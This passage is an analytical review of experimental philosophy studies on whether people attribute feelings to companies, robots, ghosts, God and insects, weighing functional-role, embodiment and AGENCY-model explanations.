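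In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) had participants read about a robot called Jimmy. In a later version of the story, from Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Its instructions are to put a box of a certain colour in front of a door, and it picks the right one every time, even after someone has shuffled the boxes. In a matching story, an undergraduate called Timmy does the same thing. In another of the original stories, Jimmy avoids something that would cause a person pain.

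According to Reuter, people without philosophical training tended to agree that Jimmy saw red, with a mean of 5.15 on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), but to deny that it felt pain (2.54). People with a philosophical background were less willing to say it saw red (3.48).

The score for seeing fits the premise about roles. Jimmy takes in information about colour and uses it to choose a box, which is much of what seeing red does for anyone. The score for pain is harder to interpret. Jimmy avoids the harmful thing, but pain also makes people anxious, makes them believe that something is wrong with their bodies and makes them want the pain to stop. Readers have little reason to think that a simple robot has any of these states. They may deny that Jimmy feels pain because so much of the role is missing, or because Jimmy is a machine. Sytsma and Machery had conceded in advance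 that a study like this couldn't fully exclude such hidden assumptions. Readers who are told that two things behave identically may still suppose that one of them can do more.

"Jimmy saw red" may not attribute a feeling. Seeing red can mean having a certain visual experience or only picking up the information that something is red. Several philosophers have objected that participants had the informational sense in mind, and *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) addresses this objection. Reuter cites a later study in which Sytsma and Ozdemir asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red and got about the same ratings. That result weakens the objection a little, although philosophers also use the word "experience" differently from other people.

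Arico and two other philosophers, Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols, raised the related worry that participants agreed that Jimmy "saw" the colour because they had no other way to say that it had processed information about the colour. So they let people choose from a list that also included "detected", "located" and "identified". Only 28% chose "Jimmy saw green", compared with 57% for Timmy. Sytsma reasonably found the second figure suspicious, since Timmy is a normal student who has just picked out a green box by looking. In his own version, with 90 people, 42% said that Jimmy saw the colour and 67.5% said that Timmy did. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", to match the other options, slightly more than half chose it for Jimmy. Overall, people are divided about whether Jimmy sees, and the original mean of 5.15 probably overstates how willing they are to say that it does.

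The question that matters most for the functional-role explanation is whether people's answers about a robot change when its function does. Sytsma and Machery had proposed that people go by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it. People were readier to grant Jimmy a neutral smell than the smell of vomit or bananas, which seemed to support this. Buckwalter and Phelan challenged it in two experiments, one about smells and one about felt emotions, in which they varied what readers would assume about the robot's function. The attributions followed those assumptions, and valence made no difference. (Sytsma has since raised doubts about the valence proposal himself.)

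Jimmy was a machine throughout, so a difference in physical make-up can't explain why people attributed more feelings to it under some descriptions than under others. This is better evidence for the functional-role explanation than anything in the Acme studies. Still, a robot with a purpose that calls for emotion may strike readers as more like a person in other ways too. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also argues from his own experiments that robots are of limited use for studying what people think about experience. And Buckwalter and Phelan's finding concerns changes in a robot's function, so it doesn't show how a living thing with exactly the same function would have scored.

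### Phelan and Buckwalter's general case

Phelan and Buckwalter went on to argue that ordinary people define every kind of mental state by its causal role, meaning its relations to the environment, behaviour and other mental states. Philosophers call this analytic functionalism, because it is a claim about what mental words mean. Mark Phelan's summary of the argument, *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, quotes Lewis's remark that one can test such a claim like any other hypothesis about the meaning of words.

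Phelan and Buckwalter's argument is an inference to the best explanation. People grant feelings to robots when the description suggests the right function, and they grant emotions to a ghost that fills the right causal roles. Phelan and Buckwalter reviewed the experiments that seemed to show that people require a living body, and concluded that many of them did not control for function. If differences in function can explain all these results, there is no need to suppose that people have a separate rule about bodies.

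Phelan, Arico and Nichols had already argued that people take sentences about a group's mental states to be about its members. In his summary, Phelan uses this to argue that judgments about groups don't support the embodiment explanation. If people aren't judging the group itself, their judgments can't show that they care about its lack of a body. By the same reasoning, their judgments can't show that they care about its lack of a functional role either. So even if Phelan and Buckwalter are right about what mental words mean, they have supported only the premise about roles. The premise that people think groups lack the relevant states still depends mostly on Sytsma and Machery's studies, which are the weaker part of the evidence.

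Some results are also awkward for the general claim. Reuter mentions experiments in which people judged how happy someone was partly by how morally good her life was. A selfish life needn't change what contentment feels like, what causes it or what it causes, so selfishness shouldn't affect these judgments if the concept of happiness is purely functional. He also describes a study by Sytsma and Snater (2021), who asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of them, including the brain. The duplicate should have states with all the same roles as the original's. Yet "would feel pain when she is injured" averaged only 4.25 out of 7, and "would have dreams when she sleeps" averaged 3.98. Participants may have doubted that the copy would be alive and working, and as Reuter points out, they weren't asked about its physical traits for comparison. The result is no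 easier to explain if people go by physical make-up, since that was the same too. According to Reuter, most researchers still regard physical make-up as a central factor in attributions of conscious states, and he cites Phelan and Buckwalter as the exception.

### Evidence of a feeling, or the feeling itself

People might use a role as evidence of a feeling without thinking that the feeling is that role, just as they treat smoke as evidence of fire without defining fire as whatever produces smoke. In the comments on Phelan's summary, Eric Thomson raised this objection with the example of a grandmother who has lost an arm and still feels pain in it. She can say what usually causes such a pain and that it is unpleasant, but to her it is a pain because of how it feels. Thomson suggested that people may have two ways of attributing pain, one based on its role and one based on having it themselves.

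The experiments above can't settle this. Participants judged something else's mind from a description of its behaviour or function, so they would have had to rely on the functional role whichever view they held. Sytsma and Machery acknowledged that people might have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and apply it using behavioural or functional cues.

Phelan answered by adding representation to the functional roles. On his view, people think of pain as damage to the body and of the experience of pain as a representation of that damage. Experiences are therefore "not simply functional states", he said, because what they represent also matters. When Thomson asked whether representation was itself a matter of function, Phelan said that he didn't want to define it purely in those terms. This is a real concession, because if experiencing pain means representing bodily damage, people could deny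 that Acme experiences pain simply because it has no body to be damaged, however its departments are organised. That would be close to the embodiment explanation for pain, but not for regret, since a company does have bad decisions to represent.

But people's use of roles as evidence may be enough to explain why they are reluctant to attribute feelings to groups. Someone who sees no sign of joy in Acme has a reason not to attribute it, whatever she thinks joy is. Someone else might insist that Acme is overjoyed even though nothing in the company does what joy does. This should strike her as a contradiction if the role defines joy, but as groundless but possible if the role is only evidence. Researchers could easily ask people which it is, both for a company and for a person.

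### What would count against it

The notion of function is so broad that a defender of this explanation could apply it to almost any result. If people grant more feelings to a thing with a face, the defender can say that a face suggests an ability to express emotion. If people grant more to flesh than to metal, the defender can say that living tissue suggests the thing can be injured and will try to avoid injury. *Attribution functionalism* (2026) makes this kind of case against the main experiments on embodiment, arguing that the versions with a body also led readers to assume that the thing could do more. That may be true, and experimenters should check for it. But if every cue counts as a cue about function, no finding could show that people care about anything else.

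Defenders of the functional-role explanation can also answer counterevidence by distinguishing abstract from concrete roles. If people hesitate to call a company depressed even though it has the abstract role of depression, a defender can say that they were looking for the concrete role. That may well be right about the stockbroker story, but defenders need to specify what the concrete role includes before they see the ratings. Otherwise, they can explain any low score by pointing to some missing detail.

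Experimenters can deal with both problems by measuring assumed function separately. They could have one set of participants read about a company, a robot and a person, and rate how likely each is to do what a frightened person does, such as attending to the threat, dropping other goals, retreating and trembling. Other participants would read the same descriptions and say which of the three is afraid. If the functional-role explanation fully accounts for these judgments, participants should attribute fear equally to things with the same function ratings, regardless of whether those things have bodies or members. If they still attributed less fear to a company than to a robot with the same ratings, something other than function would have to explain the difference.

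## Having a body: the embodiment explanation

According to the embodiment explanation, people deny feelings to groups because a group lacks a body, or a body of the right kind. People may go by behaviour and function when they decide whether something has beliefs or plans, but they also look for such a body before they say that it feels anything. If people thought a robot and a company were equally able to act afraid, but still attributed less fear to the company, one obvious reason would be that the robot has a body.

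### Three claims about bodies

"A body of the right kind" can mean several things. Phelan, who rejects the embodiment explanation, takes it in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* to mean that people attribute feelings only to things with the right kind of biological body. We can call this the living-body claim. The likeness claim is that people require a body that looks or moves like ours. The single-body claim is that they require only that the thing have a body of its own, whether of flesh, metal or wood.

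All three exclude Acme, but for different reasons. Acme's staff are alive, but hardly anyone thinks of them as its flesh. If an accountant breaks her leg, Acme doesn't have a broken leg. Someone who did think of employees as a company's cells, as some biologists think of the ants in a colony, could accept the living-body claim and still believe that a company feels pain. The likeness claim excludes Acme more simply, because a set of factories and offices looks nothing like a person. (The AGENCY model also gives weight to eyes and motion, but as cues that prompt people to see an agent, not as things a feeling creature must have.)

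The single-body claim needs explaining because Acme has many physical parts. It may own a headquarters, warehouses and vans. But it could sell them all, rent others and still be Acme, and a warehouse fire would cost it money without injuring it. Suppose the whole staff moved into one walking machine and ran the company from there. The move should make people at least a little readier to say that the company can feel pain if they care about having a single body, but it should make no difference if they care about having a living one.

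Experimenters have mostly used simpler cases, which meet some of these requirements and not others:

| | Living body | Body like ours | Body of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Robot in human form | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enchanted chair | No | No | Yes |
| Ghost | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| God | No | No | No |
| Acme | No | No | No |

These claims are about what people require before they grant feelings, so cases where people grant feelings test them better than cases where people deny them. People who deny feelings to a robot may still accept any kind of body and require something else as well. But if people grant feelings to a thing without a living body, the living-body claim is false, at least as a strict rule. The single-body claim is the hardest to refute, because everything with a living or humanlike body has a body, so any evidence against it is also evidence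 against the other two claims.

Each claim also has a milder version, in which a body makes people more willing to attribute feelings but is not necessary. Some of the best-known evidence supports only this version.

### Human brains in robot bodies

Companies differ from people in many ways besides having no biological body, so Knobe wanted to find something that lacked such a body but was otherwise almost exactly like a human being. He thought Huebner had found it. Huebner asked people to imagine a robot that behaves just as a human would on every psychological test.

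Huebner also varied the body separately from what controls it, giving the character either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor. Each participant read about one of the four combinations and rated their agreement with two sentences about the character on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, with 95 people, one sentence was about believing that 2 + 2 = 4 and the other was about feeling pain. In the second, with 109, the sentences were "It believes that triangles have three sides" and "It feels happy when it gets what it wants".

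Belief ratings did not differ reliably between the four characters in either experiment, but ratings of pain and happiness did, and they were highest for the ordinary human. The table compares each of the other characters with him.

| Compared with a human who has a human brain | Pain | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Human body, processor | Lower (p = .014) | Lower (p = .041) |
| Robot body, human brain | Lower (p = .027) | No reliable difference |
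| Robot body, processor | Lower (p < .001) | Lower (p = .004) |

The results for pain fit the living-body claim well, since replacing either the body or the brain with a machine lowered the ratings. When Sytsma separately asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. People aren't always right about their own reasons, but these are the reasons the living-body claim predicts.

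The results for happiness were different. Putting a processor in a human body lowered the ratings, but putting a human brain in a robot body had no reliable effect. Knobe wrote in Scientific American that people attributed more consciousness to a creature with a human-looking body even when the researchers took account of whether it had a brain or a processor. That fairly summarizes the comparison between the two characters with human brains in the pain experiment, but not the happiness experiment. If anything, people rating happiness seem to have cared more about whether the character had a brain or a processor than about how its body looked, which would count somewhat against the likeness claim. But this is uncertain, because the ratings for the two mixed characters did not differ reliably.

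People were divided over whether the robot feels happy, although Knobe also described them as unwilling to say that it does, just as they are unwilling to say it of a corporation. For the robot with a processor, the numbers who agreed, disagreed and did neither were close enough to an even three-way split that chance could explain the difference (p = .41). Opinion about pain was divided too. Of the 23 people who read about a robot with a human brain, 9 agreed that it felt pain and 7 disagreed. Of the 25 who read about a human with a processor, 11 agreed and 8 disagreed.

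In contrast, when Knobe and Prinz asked whether Acme can feel happy or sad, the average answer was 1.8 on a seven-point scale. The scales and wording differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it looks as though the lack of a living body leaves people unsure, whereas they are nearly certain that a company has no feelings. Even if a living body matters, something else probably also makes people deny feelings to the company.

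To account for the gap between feelings and thoughts, the embodiment explanation also needs a change of body to lower attributions of feeling *more* than attributions of belief. This would show up as an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another, but neither of Huebner's experiments found a significant one (p = .13 for pain and .16 for happiness). In the pain experiment, even the belief ratings for the robot with a processor were lower than those for the human, though not quite significantly (p = .086). With only about 25 people per character, the experiments could easily have missed a real interaction. Their results suggest the asymmetry Knobe describes but don't quite establish it.

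### God and Google

The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner included a being with no body at all in a large survey in 2007. More than 1,200 people took part, and Reuter explains that they compared characters two at a time, answering questions such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The characters also included babies, adults, a dead person, a robot and God. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the answers. The psychologists called one of them "experience", which covers capacities such as hunger, pain, fear and rage, and the other "agency", which covers capacities such as thought, memory and planning. (This is not the "agency" of the AGENCY model.)

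People credited God with thought, memory and planning but not with pleasure, pain or fear. The researchers later compared God directly with Google Corporation, and Knobe reported in Scientific American that the pattern was exactly the same for both. God isn't made up of other minds, so the idea that people deny feelings to groups because groups contain other minds can't explain God's scores. Not having a body could explain both results, and it is one of the few things God and Google have in common.

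But God, as most believers conceive of him, also differs from us in that nothing can injure, starve or threaten him, so he has no use for pain, hunger or fear. People might deny him these feelings for that reason, and deny them to Google for some other reason. It is harder to explain this way why people deny him pleasure, since an almighty being could presumably still enjoy things.

God's low place in the ranking also doesn't show that people think God feels nothing, because participants had to make comparisons. A participant who has to say whether God or a frog is more capable of feeling hunger will probably choose the frog, even if she thinks God is capable of a little. Believers often speak of God's love and anger, and they sometimes mean this literally.

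The survey and later ones like it also show that a living body isn't enough for a high rating. According to Reuter, people credit babies, adults and mammals with a wide range of conscious states. They rate frogs, beetles and patients in a persistent vegetative state lower, but still credit them with some. Frogs and beetles might score lower because their bodies are less like ours, but the patients have human bodies, so likeness doesn't explain their lower rating. The patients differ from other adults mainly in what they can do, and perhaps in what people know about their brains.

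### Clothed and naked

Huebner and the Harvard psychologists used characters that lack an ordinary body. In a 2011 study, Kurt Gray, Knobe and their colleagues instead made people think about a body more than usual. Knobe and Gray had come across a book of photographs that showed each model twice on facing pages, once clothed and once naked, in the same pose and with the same expression.

Each participant saw only one photograph and judged how capable the model was compared with the average person. Some questions were about self-control and planning, and others were about feeling fear or pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned people to a clothed or a naked picture, so any difference in the answers should be due to the clothes.

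Seeing the model naked led people to rate her as less capable of planning and self-control but more capable of fear and pleasure. Knobe says that ratings rose on every measure of feeling the researchers used. If nakedness led people to treat her as an object, one might expect all the ratings to fall. Knobe concludes that attention to a person's body makes people think of her less as an object than as an animal, with more of the capacities we share with animals and fewer of the distinctively human ones.

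This trade-off fits well with what people say about companies. If thinking about a body makes people attribute more feeling and less planning to something, then something without a body should seem able to plan but unable to feel, which is roughly how people describe Acme. No other finding about bodies explains both parts of this pattern.

Unlike a company, though, a clothed model still has a body, and participants knew this, so the study doesn't show that people attribute feelings only to things with bodies. It supports the milder version of the embodiment explanation, that drawing attention to a body makes feelings seem more likely. A naked picture also conveys other information. A person without clothes can get cold, and someone willing to pose naked may seem less inhibited, which would affect guesses about both pleasure and self-control.

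Gray also raised attributions of feeling by asking people to judge a person's attractiveness and by showing them pornographic images, but these methods have the same weakness. Giving people information about a person's blood type also raised them, and this method avoids the difficulty because blood type has no obvious bearing on how easily someone is frightened or how much they enjoy themselves. If that result is solid, it is probably the best evidence that thinking about a body affects attributions of feeling directly, and not just by changing people's ideas of what the person can do.

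Knobe concludes that people have two separate processes for judging minds. One is for beliefs and goals, and may well resemble the way a scientist tries to explain behaviour. The other is for feelings, and is closely tied to awareness of the body. This would give the embodiment explanation a reason it needs for why Acme's lack of a body should count against its feeling pain but not against its having plans.

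But saying that there are two processes mostly restates the difference, without explaining why the process for feelings should depend on bodies. Perhaps people associate feelings with sensations in their own bodies, such as a pounding heart or an aching tooth, but don't associate a belief, such as that triangles have three sides, with any bodily sensation. A body would then be more relevant to fear and pain than to regret, which often comes with no noticeable sensation.

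### The enchanted chair

Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a powerful sorceress had given a mind. The chair thinks, makes plans and asks for things, and it complains when people don't carry out its requests accurately. They asked, "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?" Sytsma and Machery report a mean answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the same question about Acme.

A chair isn't alive and looks very little like a person, so if the participants meant what they said, the result counts against both the living-body claim and the likeness claim. It doesn't count against the single-body claim, because the chair is still one object with its own boundaries, in one place. The comparison with Acme even fits that claim, since the chair has a body and scored high, while Acme has none and scored low.

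Knobe and Prinz instead took the chair as evidence for a rule against attributing feelings to things made of other agents. But unlike Acme, the chair has its own body and has no members, so we can't tell from the result which difference matters.

A defender of the living-body claim might reply that magic brings the chair to life. Enchanted objects in fairy tales often behave much like animals, and readers may picture the chair stamping its legs or hanging its head. They would then be imagining it with something like a living body, or at least one that moves like ours. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim considerably. If a wooden chair counts as living because it complains, people are judging whether something is alive by what it does, and the living-body claim becomes hard to distinguish from the functional-role explanation.

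Sytsma and Machery still prefer the functional reading. The chair is an individual with its own mind and behaviour, and because it is magical, they expect people to assume that it can show all the usual signs of happiness and sadness. They don't expect people to assume this about Acme. The description partly supports their expectation about the chair, since a chair that complains about poor service is already behaving as though it were annoyed.

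The comparison is also unfair to Acme, because readers learn from the story that the chair has a mind but learn no such thing about the company. Once a story has given a chair a mind, it may seem pedantic to insist that it can't be sad. Knobe and Prinz acknowledged this problem and noted that they had no data on whether people would attribute feelings to a corporation that a sorceress had enchanted. Testing this would be very useful, because an enchanted company that complained and made requests would still have no body and would still consist of its employees. A score near 5.6 would mean that neither fact is much of an obstacle to attributing feelings, while a score near 1.8 would somewhat weaken the functional-role explanation.

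### The ghost and the living man

The chair case did not rule out the single-body claim. Buckwalter and Phelan tested that claim more directly by comparing a disembodied ghost, whose emotions had the appropriate causes and effects, with a living counterpart. People were no less willing to call the ghost happy or angry than to call the living man so. Phelan presents this result in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* as a challenge to the embodiment explanation.

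Huebner kept behaviour the same and changed what the body was made of. Buckwalter and Phelan instead removed the body while keeping the causal roles the same, which is a good design for testing whether a body matters. If people required a body of some kind, they should have given the ghost lower ratings, but they did not. This counts against all three claims, at least for happiness and anger.

Ghosts count most against the living-body claim, because a ghost is by definition dead, and it isn't easy to see how a defender could explain that away. Defenders of the other claims have a better reply, because people usually imagine ghosts in the shape of a person. Ghosts in stories stand in corridors and wear clothes, so even if the experimenters call a ghost disembodied, readers may picture a face and clenched fists. Defenders could then modify the likeness claim to require that a thing look as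 though it had a body like ours. They could also keep the single-body claim if a visible figure in a particular place counts as a body.

The ghost was also once a living man. People may find it natural that someone who could be angry when alive should still be angry after death, without thinking that a mind that had never had a body could be angry. Acme was never alive, so on this view the ghost case would not be evidence about how people think of Acme. But the embodiment explanation would have changed from "people require a body" to "people require a body, or the appearance of one, or a past one". Each amendment is plausible enough by itself, but a theory that needs all of them is harder to test.

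People readily attribute happiness and anger to the ghost but rank God low for feelings, though neither has a body. This could be because people picture the ghost as a man and mostly don't picture God as one, which would fit the view that bodies matter. Someone who thinks that function matters could instead point out that the ghost has wants that others can frustrate, while nothing can frustrate God. To decide between these explanations, experimenters could describe two spirits. One never had a body and has no shape or location, but it cares about things and can lose them. The other appears as a man but lacks nothing and fears nothing. If function is what matters, people should attribute more feeling to the shapeless spirit.

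The ghost experiment also tested only emotions, such as happiness and anger, which are not the feelings that seem to need a body most. Angry ghosts are common in stories, but a ghost with a toothache would seem absurd. People might well believe that a ghost can feel every emotion and still deny that it can feel hunger or pain.

### Does a body only suggest what a thing can do?

Phelan developed his and Buckwalter's complaint about uncontrolled function in *Attribution functionalism* (Mind and Language, 2026). According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, he defends what he calls extreme attribution functionalism, the view that functional information alone "proximally" guides people's attributions of every mental state, including seeing red and feeling pain.

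The word "proximally" is important because it allows bodies to have an indirect effect. Suppose people attribute more pain to a robot with skin than to one without. The skin itself might make them think of feeling. Or they might reason unconsciously that a robot with skin can detect a burn and pull its arm away, and attribute pain for that reason. In the second case, the skin matters only as evidence about function, and function directly produces the attribution. Phelan's view excludes only the first case, in which a bodily cue has its own influence.

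To show that having a body leads people to attribute feelings, an experimenter has to change the body while keeping constant what people think the thing can do. Phelan argues that the key experiments did not do this. He says that in two studies, the "embodied" versions had richer functional affordances (things a feature makes possible for its owner, as legs make it possible to run away) than the comparison versions. If the version with a body also seems able to do more, either difference could explain the higher ratings for its feelings.

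He calls the error systematic, meaning that it runs in the same direction across the experiments. This is more damaging than ordinary sloppiness, which would sometimes favour the version without a body and might cancel out over many studies. If the extra abilities always favour the version with a body, repeating the experiments with more participants would only produce the same misleading result more reliably.

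The charge could apply to evidence of the kind discussed here. Unlike a frog, God has no body, but he also has nothing to fear. A naked model shows more of the body, but can also get cold. The charge is harder to apply to Huebner's robots, because he told participants that the robot behaves like a human. But he was describing its performance on psychological tests, and participants may not have taken this to cover tears or trembling. They may also have assumed that a processor merely follows its program, so that the robot never really wants what it gets. Even if they believed everything about its behaviour, they could have doubted that its inner states were related to one another as ours are. Knobe argued that because the robot behaved like a human, only the body could explain the difference, but this overlooks the relations among inner states, which are also part of a functional role.

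Gray's blood-type experiment looks the least vulnerable to a functional explanation. One could invent one, perhaps that blood reminds people of injury and the need to avoid it, but then the information would only direct attention to the body, which is what the embodiment explanation is about.

Even if Phelan is right that the descriptions in these experiments differ in function as well as in body, that shows only that the experiments can't separate the two. It doesn't show that function caused the whole difference, or that the body contributed nothing. The abstract on PhilPeople carefully says that little compelling evidence remains *against* extreme attribution functionalism, which doesn't mean that there is compelling evidence for it. Much of the positive case has to come from the ghost experiment and from the experiments in which people attributed more feeling to a robot once they understood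 its function differently.

Removing the effect of function by measuring it would also be difficult. An experimenter might ask people what each character can do, and find that differences in their answers account for all the differences in attributed pain. This would not establish Phelan's explanation, because people who think a body of flesh feels pain will also expect it to flinch, so their belief about pain may have produced their belief about flinching. A better method is to describe in detail what the characters do, keep this the same for both, and check that readers believe the description.

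Some of the disputed results may not replicate, in which case they would need neither kind of explanation. A team that included Phelan tried to replicate 40 experimental philosophy studies from 2003 to 2015 and succeeded with about 70% of them, according to PhilPeople. That rate is fairly good for this sort of research, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on one experiment with two dozen people per condition.

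If the charge holds, the embodiment explanation becomes part of the functional-role explanation for companies. People would be reacting to Acme's lack of a body only because of what it stops Acme from doing. Acme's walking machine would then make people more willing to attribute feelings to Acme only so far as it let the company do more of what a feeling creature does. Enclosing all the staff in one metal shell would have no effect by itself.

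If the charge fails, the evidence shows at most that a body makes people readier to attribute feelings. The strict living-body claim is very hard to maintain against both the chair and the ghost. The likeness claim holds only if people see a human shape in both, which is easier to believe of the ghost. Only the ghost counts against the single-body claim, which also has the advantage of separating robots from companies, as people seem to do. Researchers have tested this claim least, because nobody has given a company a body and asked people again whether it has feelings.

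The embodiment explanation has better support for some feelings than for others. Neither the chair experiment nor the ghost experiment was about pain. In Huebner's studies, replacing the human body with a robot's reliably affected attributions of pain but not of happiness. In the ratings of Acme, regret about a decision also scored well above excruciating pain. The lack of a body could explain much of the low score for pain, but not why regret scored so much higher, unless people think regret needs a body less than pain does.

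## Looking and acting like an agent: the AGENCY model

Bodies also provide cues that people react to. A dog's eyes follow whoever is holding a biscuit, and it moves without being pushed. According to the AGENCY model, people notice a few simple cues like these and feel inclined to attribute feelings before they have thought about it. A company has no eyes and people never see it move, so on this explanation they never feel inclined to attribute feelings to it.

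### From a cue to an inclination

Arico, Fiala and colleagues proposed the model in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011) to explain how people come to attribute conscious states to other things. Suppose a man finds a wasp in his kitchen.

1. He detects a cue. The model's cues are eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour. The wasp has eyes, changes course in mid-air and dodges his newspaper.
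2. He automatically classes the wasp as an agent.
3. Having classed it as an agent, he feels inclined to attribute feelings to it. It strikes him as angry.
4. Slower reasoning may then overrule the inclination. Perhaps he has read that a wasp's brain is too simple for anger, and if someone asks him, he says that it feels nothing.

The inclination in the third step is weaker than a belief. *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013), a master's thesis that defends and extends the model, illustrates this with a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. Heider and Simmel asked 34 people to write down what happened, and 33 described the shapes as agents. The other person described them as geometric shapes and wrote "it", but near the end she called one triangle "he". None of these people can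 have believed that triangles have minds. Adleberg thinks they weren't just using a figure of speech either, because when she watches such a film, the triangles look to her as if they are fighting. Shapes that travel in a straight line at a constant speed don't usually have this effect, so the cue can't be motion alone.

Arico and colleagues make two claims. If people class a thing as an agent, they will typically feel inclined to attribute conscious states to it. And they will typically have a *quick, automatic* inclination to do so only if they class it as an agent. Adleberg calls these the sufficiency thesis and the necessity thesis. She sometimes states the necessity thesis more strongly, as the claim that people can have no intuition at all that a thing is conscious unless they see it as an agent. The original wording allows for people to come to see a thing as conscious slowly, by some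 other route, which matters a good deal for companies.

### Microsoft and the wasp

Microsoft is an agent in the sense that matters to philosophers like List, because it has goals and makes decisions. The AGENCY model uses the word in a much more basic sense. As Adleberg explains it, we class a thing as an agent when we see it as able to respond to its surroundings and cause its own actions. It doesn't have to be able to reason about what to do or know right from wrong, so a wasp easily qualifies. Microsoft can plan a ten-year strategy and people may still not class it as an agent in this sense, because nobody sees it move or look at anything.

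The word "agency" has caused some confusion. In the survey of frogs, God and other characters, frogs scored much lower on "agency" than on "experience", which looks like a counterexample to a theory that ties feelings to agents. Arico and colleagues reply that people do see frogs as agents in the minimal sense, even if frogs are poor at planning.

### Two seconds to answer

Arico and colleagues wanted to measure the inclination before reasoning could overrule it, so they limited the time people had to answer. According to Adleberg, participants had two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of an entity with a property. The entities were mammals, birds, insects, plants, artifacts, vehicles, and moving and stationary natural objects. The properties included "feels pain", "feels happy", "feels anger" and "feels pride", as well as "hunts", "made of metal" and "is a living thing". The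 researchers combined the answers about pain, happiness and anger into one measure of simple feelings.

Insects were the most informative category because they show the cues, but many people doubt on reflection that insects feel anything. Almost everyone thinks dogs feel pain, so a fast "yes" about a dog could come from an impulse or from a settled opinion.

The response rates below come from Adleberg. The speeds come from a summary of the study in Björnsson and Shepherd's *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020).

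| Kind of thing | "Yes" to a simple feeling | Speed of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 70% | Slower |
| Plants | 10% | Slower |
| Vehicles | 6% | Faster |
| Natural objects that move | 6% | Faster |

Both accounts compare the times without giving them in milliseconds. Björnsson and Shepherd mention that participants saw pictures, whereas Adleberg mentions words, and this difference affects what the study tested. A picture of an ant shows its eyes and legs. If participants saw the word "ant" instead, they were responding to something they knew had these cues, not to the cues themselves.

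The rates alone don't favour the AGENCY model over its rivals. Insects can flee, hunt and struggle when trapped, so the functional-role explanation also predicts that people will attribute more feeling to them than to plants or lorries. Each insect also has a living body of its own. The case for the model therefore depends mostly on how long people took to say no.

### What a slow "no" means

Arico and colleagues think that people are slow to deny feelings to an ant because they first have to overcome an impulse to attribute them. On this account, the cues incline a participant to treat the ant as an agent with feelings, competing processes work against this, and she needs time to resolve the conflict. A lorry prompts no such impulse, so she can immediately deny that it is in pain.

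But she may simply have been unsure. Participants said yes about insects 70% of the time, the most even split of the four categories. People tend to take longer over hard questions, so she could have hesitated without having an impulse to suppress. Scientists have argued for generations about whether insects have feelings. Chittka (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, recalls that the entomologist Auguste Forel firmly rejected the view, popular in his day, that insects are reflex machines.

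The slow denials about plants are harder to explain with the model. Participants were slower to deny feelings to plants than to vehicles, even though plants have no eyes, rarely move visibly, and don't interact with people, so they shouldn't prompt any impulse. Insects and plants are both alive, so perhaps people hesitate to deny feelings to anything living, and the cues have little effect. That would fit the embodiment explanation better, at least the version that emphasises a living body.

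It is also doubtful that slow reasoning did the overruling, because even the slowest participants answered within two seconds, which leaves little time to deliberate. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, objects more generally to theories that assume one answer comes only from intuition and the other only from deliberation. If he is right, "that ant is in pain" and "ants are too simple for pain" could both be quick intuitions, and the delay would show a conflict between them rather than between impulse and reason.

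A follow-up could separate conflict from uncertainty by asking people beforehand, with no time limit, how sure they are that insects feel nothing. People who are completely sure should still be slower to say no about an ant than about a lorry if the cues produce an impulse, but not if the delay comes from uncertainty.

### What the model implies about companies

According to the AGENCY model, a reader doesn't class Acme as an agent in the minimal sense because it has no eyes, doesn't move in a distinctive way and doesn't interact with her. She therefore feels no impulse to attribute pain or joy to it. If the model is right, when asked whether Acme is in pain, she should say no as quickly as she would about a lorry.

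The speeded task included no groups, so it didn't test this prediction. Groups would be easy to add, but the comparison would need care. "Microsoft" may take longer to process than "lorry" because it is harder to picture. Researchers could correct for this by also timing how long people take to deny something uncontroversial, such as that Microsoft is made of metal, and checking whether they take any longer to deny that it feels pain. They would also need to make sure that participants were thinking of the company and not its staff, because wondering which was meant would slow their answers for a reason unrelated to the model.

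The premise that companies show none of the cues is also questionable. Microsoft answers letters, matches its rivals' prices and sues people, and most people would call that interactive behaviour. A defender could reply that nobody sees Microsoft do any of this. A customer sees a letter or talks to a lawyer, and any impulse she has to attribute feelings will be about the lawyer. Adleberg makes a similar point about God. The survey described him to participants as the creator of the universe and the source of knowledge, power and love, which might bring planning and morality to mind without triggering the minimal classification. She suggests that people might attribute more feeling to God after a story or film clip in which he moves and responds. The same could be true of Acme, since a reader who sees only its name and a verb gets none of these cues.

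Groups can sometimes show the cues. Adleberg describes an experiment by the psychologists Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres that was like Heider and Simmel's but replaced each shape with a group of shapes. When a group moved in a unified, purposeful way, viewers described it as having intentions and desires. When asked how many characters the film contained, they tended to count each group as one. The model therefore doesn't rule out people attributing feelings to groups, but a company isn't the sort of group that people see moving together.

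Bloom and Veres's viewers attributed intentions and desires, though, and Adleberg doesn't mention any feelings. The shapes in each group also kept their formation, so viewers may have seen one object with gaps in it. Bloom and Veres left open whether a swarm of shapes moving relative to one another would have the same effect. A flock of starlings turning together would be closer to that case, and it would be interesting to know whether people ever feel that the *flock* is frightened.

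### A missing impulse is not a denial

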